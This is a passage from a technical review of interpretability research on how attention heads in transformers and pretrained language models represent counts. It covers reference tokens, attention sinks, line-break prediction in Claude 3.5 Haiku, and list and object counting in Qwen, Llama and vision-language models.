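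The frozen heads tended to spread their attention widely. Compared with other heads in the same layers, they had higher normalised entropy (0.837 against 0.678) and gave less attention to the latest 64 tokens (19.0% against 40.7%). With the same amount of training data, freezing these heads harmed the model less than removing them, so their values were still useful. A head that computes frequencies by uniform attention would fit this description.

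The method might also select and freeze reference heads that handle large counts, because their weights change so little from one count to the next that their measured variance is small. Further training could then move the count elsewhere in the model, or the model could lose it with little effect on perplexity.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied when in training the computed weights begin to matter. They calculated how much attention each type of token gives to every other type on average over a corpus. This average class mass doesn't change with how often a word occurs in the text at hand. Early in training, replacing the heads with these averages didn't change the loss of three Pythia language models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters. The replacement began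 to raise the loss at about the time induction heads appeared.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) also attributes most of the disadvantage of attention that is fixed from the start of training to its inability to form induction heads. An induction head has to find an earlier copy of a token, which input-independent weights can't do. This is enough to explain the disadvantage, so these experiments don't show that language models also need weights that encode counts.

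*Why Attention Fails* (2025) reports that transformers for predicting time series performed about as well on electricity and traffic data when every attention weight was set to 1/T, where T is the number of tokens. This made attention a plain average of the values, so any information that passed between positions had to be in the values.

The opposite experiment fixes the values. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes replacing values in the last third of the attention layers with ones that depend only on the original token. All copies of a token then have the same value in those layers, as the class-mass formula requires. If a model trained this way could still count, the count would have to come from the weights or from the repeated values they average, not from context stored in each copy.

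### Scores that see only part of the head

Interventions take a lot of compute in large models, so researchers often use scores to decide which heads to examine. Many of these scores use only the attention weights. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, prove that such scores can't distinguish two heads with the same attention weights but different outputs, because any function of the weights alone gives both heads the same score.

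One proposed score multiplies each token's attention weight by how strongly its transformed value points towards the correct answer. In an illustrative example, one head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing relevant to the answer "Yuki". Another head puts only 0.08 on "Eiffel Tower" but raises the score of "Yuki". A score based on weights alone ranks the first head higher, while the proposed score ranks the second higher. The two scores agree if all tokens push equally towards the answer.

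Gema and colleagues tested whether including the values in a head's score matters in practice. They disabled the highest-scoring heads in six models, using either their score or the same formula without the values, and asked questions about a fact hidden in a long text. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen with their score reduced answer quality from 0.401 to zero, while disabling 50 chosen without the values reduced it to 0.148. The two scores did about equally well in two models. In Gemma-3-27B, the score without values found the more important heads. Disabling 20 of them reduced answer quality to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen with the values included. Including the values made the method more reliable overall, but it did not improve the results in every model.

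Scores that use only the values cannot distinguish three "a"s from seven, because the reference head has identical values in both cases. Multiplying each token's weight by its value does not fully solve the problem. The "a"s determine the count, but they still score zero because their values are zero.

Kobayashi and colleagues combine the weights and values by measuring the length of each transformed vector after it is multiplied by its attention weight. In BERT, the transformed vectors are shorter for common words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so an analysis of weights alone would have missed this pattern. Their method also recovered better word alignments from a translation model than the weights did.

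Length is still an incomplete measure of influence. Suppose that a reference token has the value 0, three selected tokens have the value 1, and the output is 3/4. The reference token's contribution has length zero, and setting its value to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. But if an experimenter removes the token from the softmax, the remaining weights add up to 1. The output is then 1 however many tokens are selected, so it no longer carries the count.

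Kobayashi and colleagues also mention an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the size of the weights on BERT's separators did not affect its predictions of missing words. This is evidence against the separators serving as reference tokens in ordinary prediction, though not necessarily in a task that requires counting.

### How a swap can mislead

Prompts of different lengths are a common source of error. Suppose A is a BOS token followed by three "a"s, and B is a BOS token followed by seven. B has eight weights of 1/8, but A has only four positions to copy them into. If the experimenter copies the first four and rescales them to add up to one, each becomes 1/4 and the computed count is 3, as if the weights carried no information. Without rescaling, the BOS weight is 1/8 and the count is 7, but the four weights add up to only 1/2. Replacing other letters with "a"s is safer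 because it keeps the length fixed.

Weights and values from different strings can be mismatched even when the strings have equal lengths. For example, suppose a head scores "a" higher than other letters by ln 2 and averages the same 1s and 0s as the uniform head. String A has "a"s in the last three of ten positions, and string B has them in the last seven. The head outputs 6/13 (0.46) for A and 14/17 (0.82) for B. With B's weights and A's values, it outputs 6/17 (0.35). The frequency of "a" appears to fall although B has more "a"s, because B's weights favour four positions that hold other letters in A. With A's weights and B's values, the head outputs 10/13 (0.77).

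Swapping the weights lowers the output by 0.11 and swapping the values raises it by 0.31, a net rise of 0.20. Swapping both raises it by 0.36, so the other 0.16 appears only when weights and values change together. Adler and colleagues split a head's departure from its average behaviour into one part for unusual weights and another for values changed by context. A two-part split like this has to assign any joint effect to one of the parts. Repeating the swap with the "a"s in different positions shows how much the result depends on their arrangement.

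Later layers can also hide an effect. Suppose two heads both write 1/(1+w), and an MLP computes the count from their average. Giving only one of them the weights for seven "a"s makes the average 3/16, so the model again computes a count of about 4.3. If the MLP instead ignored the altered head and used only the other, the change would have no effect. Gema and colleagues consider compensation by parallel paths one possible reason their score selects some first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B that single-head patching misses, but they can't rule out that the score is wrong about those heads.

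Patching heads as a group can reveal effects that patching them separately misses. In Busigin and Pinter's experiment, patching one head closed 17% of the gap and patching two others together closed 7%, but patching all three closed 39%. Gandikota and colleagues patched groups of up to 128 heads and compared their chosen groups with random heads from the same layers. They also let only the relay heads read the altered vector at the shape word, and the answer still followed the other run's panel location in 89.0% of cases. This rules out the possibility that another path carried the location.

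Finally, the model may not use a count that is present, just as it may not use a signal of position. For the reference head, a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors) can recover w perfectly from the BOS contribution even if no later layer uses it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a study of pattern tasks, separately measures whether a head's output represents the pattern and whether removing a growing set of heads changes what the model does. One can test whether the model uses a count by inserting the weights for seven into a prompt with three and checking whether the model answers seven.

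## Counting in pretrained language models

Researchers have found counts inside several large language models, mostly by copying or deleting vectors after attention heads had added their results to them. These experiments can locate a stored count but rarely show whether it came from the size of an attention weight. The most detailed evidence about the weights comes from a less obvious counting task, deciding where to break a line.

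### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose wrapped to a fixed width. To predict a break, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the maximum allowed, and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers, because tokens don't include their length. The researchers wrapped the text at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

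After the first two layers, a linear probe could recover the character count from the residual stream almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). The vectors for different counts follow a curve through a space of about six dimensions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. The model therefore uses this count, although the count is not exact. Probes choosing among 150 possible values were typically off by five characters.

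Attention heads contribute about four times as much to the count as the MLPs. Five heads in the first layer are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Each attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, but the heads switch at different points. One of them, L0H1, attends to the newline for about four tokens, while writing a vector that represents 5 to 20 characters. After the switch, it writes a vector that represents about 40 characters. During the switch, it writes a mixture of the two.

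An appendix to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* gives a simplified version with a single head. Every token after the newline gets the same weight α, and the newline keeps the rest. The newline has the value 0, and every other token has a value proportional to its number of characters, c. After j tokens:

```
weight on the newline = 1 - αj
output                = α (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_j)
```

With α = 0.1, three example lines give these results:

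| Line | Tokens | Characters | Weight on the newline | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens of 4 characters | 3 | 12 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Six tokens of 4 characters | 6 | 24 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Three tokens of 6 characters | 3 | 18 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The first two lines differ only in their weights, and the first and third differ only in their values. The weights count tokens, and the values convert that count into characters.

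The real heads split the computation in a similar way. Their attention pattern gives a rough estimate, which is the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters. The values adjust this estimate up or down if the attended tokens are unusually long or short. Gurnee and colleagues don't quantify each part's contribution, but the adjustment can't be negligible, since eight tokens make 32 characters at four characters each and 48 at six. The weights also depend somewhat on token length, because most of these heads attend more to longer tokens.

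The newline is therefore a reference token whose weight falls as the line grows. In `selector_width`, the reference token loses weight only because more tokens enter the softmax denominator, but in L0H1 the scores must also change with distance. If the newline scored higher than the other tokens by a constant amount and had 90% of the attention after four of them, it would still have 75% after twelve, but L0H1's attention has moved off the newline by then. The scores in the simplified head must change too. With α = 0.1, another token has a ninth of the newline's weight after one token and a weight equal to the newline's after nine, so the score gap has to shrink by ln 9, or about 2.2.

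Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the count after the heads had written it, and did not swap weights and values separately between lines. They came closest to testing attention when they inserted the string `@@`, which marks the start of a section in records of code changes, into ordinary prose without changing the line length. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one now also attended to `@@`, and this disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention away tended to have a larger one. The test supports a role for these heads, but it changes both their weights and the values they collect.

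### Measuring the distance to the end of the line

Other heads in Haiku, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width. The current token's query carries the character count, and the key of the previous newline carries the width of the line that ended there. The attention score is highest when the count is slightly smaller than the width, so the attention weight on the newline rises as the line fills.

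On average, each boundary head's output moves almost along a straight line as the number of remaining characters changes. The class-mass formula predicts this for a head that mixes two fixed vectors in varying proportions. The attention weights in these heads of a large pretrained model seem to carry an amount. However, that amount comes from the score, which compares two vectors that already contain counts, rather than from the number of tokens that share the attention. Averages over many prompts may also hide differences between the values.

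A single weight is ambiguous here because it rises and then falls. One boundary head, for example, writes nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku combines several such heads whose weights peak at different distances, so their combined output is different for each distance. The heads that count characters divide up the range in the same way. Large counts are hard to read from one reference token because they crowd together. Using several heads avoids some of this crowding, since each head has to be precise only within its own range.

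It isn't clear how widely other models share this mechanism. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the representation of line position in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B and Pythia 410M in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. They report that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. Finding a similar curve in another model would not prove that its heads build the curve with the attention weight on the newline, since other mechanisms could produce the same stored count.

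### A running count in a list

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) asked models to count the items in lists such as "apple, apple, apple". They used two language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, and two models that also accept images, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, CountScope, copies the internal vectors of one token into a new prompt that contains a placeholder item and a question about the number of items. The model's answer shows what count the copied vectors carry.

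For Qwen2.5, these are the probabilities of decoding the expected number from lists of up to nine items. The expected number is the position for items and one more than the position for commas.

| Position | Item, all items identical | Item, all items different | Comma after the item, all items different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
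| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Commas probably do better than the items in varied lists because they are all the same token, so a head can match them to each other. It can match "peach" to "mango" only if the model has already recognised both as list items. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's vectors with those of the first comma, the probability of the correct answer dropped by 0.75 for identical items and by 0.97 for varied lists. Without commas, Qwen2.5 still counted identical items correctly in at least 97% of cases, but Llama 3 did so in at most 25%.

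The last item in the list holds most of the information that the answer depends on. Setting its vectors to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.95, while deleting the question's vectors lowered it by only 0.03. When the researchers replaced the last item with one from a shorter list, the answer tended to be one less than the original count. The model behaved as if it had used the largest number available, and did not simply copy the last item's number.

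A head that counts with a reference token could produce the same pattern of item counts. At the fifth apple, the reference token would receive 1/6 of the attention, an MLP could turn this into a 5, and CountScope would find the 5 there. CountScope would also find a 5 there if the head had copied a 4 from the previous apple and an MLP had added one.

A further experiment partly distinguishes these two possibilities. The researchers replaced the vectors of the first few items in one list with those of the last few items in another. Suppose the source list has six apples, the target list has four, and two items are copied. The third apple in the target list then reads as 7, and the model answers 8. A head that counted the visible apples from scratch would get 3 at the third apple, since it could still attend to only three apples.

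Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a running count and updates it from the most recent value. They scored this prediction by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original one. When the question came before the list, the score for Qwen2.5 was about 0.23 with one copied item, 0.90 with two and 0.71 with three. For Llama 3 it was 0.33, 0.78 and 0.67. When the question came last, the scores for both models were only about 0.1 to 0.2. A running count explains the answers well only under some conditions. It also doesn't explain how the first list's sixth apple came to hold a 6, which a reference token could have supplied.

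The count can also restart within a list. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the final count for apples was 4, whereas a head that selected every earlier apple equally would get 6. When only one other item interrupted the apples, the count continued. A head that attends mainly to nearby apples could also produce this pattern, so the restart rules out only equal selection of all earlier apples.

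In Qwen2.5, the numbers 1 to 9 became readable one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16. This also fits a running count, because each layer can use only what earlier layers computed. If every item adds one to its predecessor's number, nine items need about nine layers. Hasani and colleagues infer that depth limits how far transformers can count. This inference is too general, since `selector_width` needs only two layers for any count its precision allows. The limit may come from the procedure these models learned.

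CountScope copies a token's entire vector, which combines everything the heads and MLPs have added to it. The method therefore can't show whether a count came from an attention weight. Researchers could test this more directly on the same lists by recording the attention weight on the first token as the number of apples rises, and then transferring only the attention weights between two lists of equal length.

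### Longer lists and divided lists

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested longer lists of identical items. The first four results columns give the share of exact answers when the models had to answer immediately. For the last column, the researchers used vertical bars to divide the list into parts of six to nine items and asked the model to write down the count for each part before adding up the counts.

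| Model | Layers | 11–20 items | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 41–50, in parts with written counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 38% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 80% | 49% | 2% | 0% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 100% | 70% | 40% | 0% | 50% |

The ranking fits the idea that deeper models count further, but a comparison of three models that also differ in size and training can't establish it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further on mathematics, answered correctly 95% of the time for 11 to 20 items and 54% for 21 to 30. It has as many layers as the ordinary version, so depth can't explain the ordinary version's lower accuracy at these lengths.

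Hasani and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models, GPT-4o from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. When answering immediately on lists of 91 to 100 items, GPT-4o was correct 24% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 20%. When the lists were split into parts of 15 to 25 items and the models wrote out the count for each part, accuracy rose to 86% and 91%, respectively. Newer models may do better.

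A reference code might be recognisable by how its errors grow. If the weight 1/(1+w) has an error of fixed size, the error in the count grows with the square of 1+w. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B's average error of 0.88 for 11 to 20 items, this rule predicts errors of 2.3, 4.3 and 7.0 for the next three ranges. The observed errors of 2.2, 5.3 and 10.5 roughly match. For Llama 3, the rule predicts 0.5, 1.0 and 1.6 from an initial error of 0.20, but the observed errors were 0.65, 4.9 and 11.9.

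Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about the internal code, because any representation that crowds large numbers together produces errors that grow with the count. The models are also biased towards particular answers. For example, Qwen2.5-7B often answers 15 when the correct count is 16, and 25 when it is 24. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* also reports behavioural tests of four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, but these can't identify the internal code either.

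The experiments with divided lists show more about how a count reaches the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the count restarts after each vertical bar, and the last item and last comma of each part hold that part's total. When the model writes the total, its attention peaks at these two tokens, mainly in layers 19 to 23. Deleting their vectors sharply lowers the probability of the correct number.

The researchers then blocked individual heads from attending to these tokens. Head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for writing the totals of the parts, and head 1 in the same layer mattered most for the final sum. Blocking attention sets a weight to zero, which also removes the corresponding value from the head's output. The result therefore identifies the connection but doesn't show whether the weight or the value carries the count. Attention peaks sharply at a token known to contain the count, which suggests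 that the heads route a number stored in the values. But the published attention patterns are averaged over configurations, so they wouldn't show a weight that varied with the size of the part.

In a last experiment, the researchers swapped one part's total between two answers. One prompt had parts of 7, 4 and 8 items, which sum to 19, and the other had parts of 5, 6 and 3, which sum to 14. After the researchers swapped the vectors at the written counts of 4 and 6 in layers 18 to 24, the model gave 21 and 12. By this stage, each part's total is available as a vector that later heads can collect, though it could still have begun as an attention weight when the model first read the list.

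Dividing the list without asking for written counts often made the results worse. In 43.6% of Llama 3's errors on lists of 11 to 30 items, the answer was the size of the largest part. This fits the earlier observation that models tend to output the largest count they have stored. In Qwen2.5-7B, such answers accounted for only 13% of the errors.

### Counting objects in images

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, searched for heads that help vision-language models count objects. They made 100 pairs of images with otherwise identical layouts but different numbers of black dots, such as three and five. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one image and replaced a single head's output with that head's output for the other image. For 43 of the 784 heads, this shifted the model's preference between the two answers by more than their threshold.

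Some of the important heads give most of their attention to the image and others give it very little:

| Head | Importance | Share of attention on the image | How often the head's strongest number matches the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 55% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 77% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 3% |
| Layer 22, head 13 | 0.289 | 53.8% | 48% |

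The last column comes from a method that translates a head's output into the words it most resembles. Che and colleagues propose that heads in the middle layers carry information from the image to the text, and that heads in late layers collect counts already present in the text positions. Experiments that replaced whole layers' vectors support this order. The image tokens determined the answer up to about layer 15. After that, their influence fell and the last prompt token's influence rose, peaking at layer 23.

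Layer 22, head 13 also mattered most for writing part totals in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B builds on that language model, so if both groups number the heads the same way, the same head may transport counts from both lists and images. It would then be a good candidate for swapping attention weights and values separately, because it already matters in two tasks.

Replacing a head's output changes the product of weights and values, so the experiment could detect a count that the head transmits but couldn't tell whether it was in the weights or the values. The reported attention shares don't settle the question because they are averages over images. A reference code would make the share change systematically with the number of dots, and a head that gives 3.4% of its attention to the image on average could still vary in this way.

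Che and colleagues also intervened directly on the attention weights. They multiplied the scores of the important heads by a constant, aiming to concentrate their attention, and combined this with extra training on synthetic images. Adding the multiplication raised accuracy on realistic images from 82.3% to 84.8%, a gain of four or five images in a test set of about 180. However, the published formula also multiplies 1.2 by each head's importance, which gives 0.96 for the most important head and much less for most others. Taken literally, the formula would spread attention out, because these factors are below 1. Either way, the result is about how well the heads work, not whether their weights encode the count.

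### What the weight on the first token indicates

Explanations of attention sinks mostly treat the first token as a place where attention does little. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023) explains sinks as an outlet for surplus attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) describes them as a kind of bias that absorbs attention and adds little to the output. *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) proposes a more active function, in which attention to the first token limits how much the other tokens mix and so keeps their vectors from becoming too similar in deep models and long texts.

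Weiss and colleagues suggested, in the case of separators, that a fixed token's weight measures how many other tokens a head has selected. This is compatible with both functions. If the first token has weight a and a value of zero, the head writes (1 − a) times the average of what it collects from the other tokens. The factor 1 − a limits mixing and becomes zero if the head has nothing to collect. It also depends on how many tokens the head selects, since the formula for a reference token gives a = 1/(1 + w exp(g)) for w selected tokens that each score g higher than the first token.

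A strong sink can even work better for large counts. If the first token scores 5 higher than each selected token, g is −5 and 1 − a is about 0.020 for three tokens and 0.045 for seven. These outputs are small but almost proportional to the count. Going from 100 to 101 selected tokens raises 1 − a by 0.0024, about 25 times as much as with equal scores. The large weight on the first token in many trained heads is therefore not evidence against counting, provided that later layers can detect small outputs.

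The accounts differ in what they predict about changes to the weight:

| Account | What should lower the weight on the first token | Effect of changing only this weight |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet for surplus attention | Finding something relevant to collect | The head writes more or less of the same content |
| Limit on mixing | Training on shorter texts or with fewer layers | Vectors become more or less alike, which affects many tasks |
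| Measure of selector width | Each additional selected token | The model's count moves to the number that fits the new weight |

An experimenter can change this weight without changing the proportions among the other tokens' weights. In a prompt with three apples and equal scores, for example, the first token and each apple have a weight of 1/4. To imitate seven apples, the experimenter lowers the first token's weight to 1/8 and multiplies each apple's weight by 7/6, so that the weights still sum to one. If the model uses the first token's weight as a count, its answer should move towards seven. The change should matter much less for questions that don't depend on the number of apples. Under the other two accounts, there is no reason for the answer to move towards seven in particular. None of the studies of Haiku, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 or the vision-language models includes this test.

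The newline in Haiku is the closest known case in a large model. Gurnee and colleagues call it an attention sink, but the heads write a useful estimate while they attend to it, and its falling weight indicates how far the line has progressed. Unlike the usual sink, it is a new token on every line, and its value carries information. It is still unknown whether the first token of a prompt ever has a similar function. A simple first step would be to record the first token's weight while a list of identical items grows, because any head whose weight stays constant could be excluded immediately.
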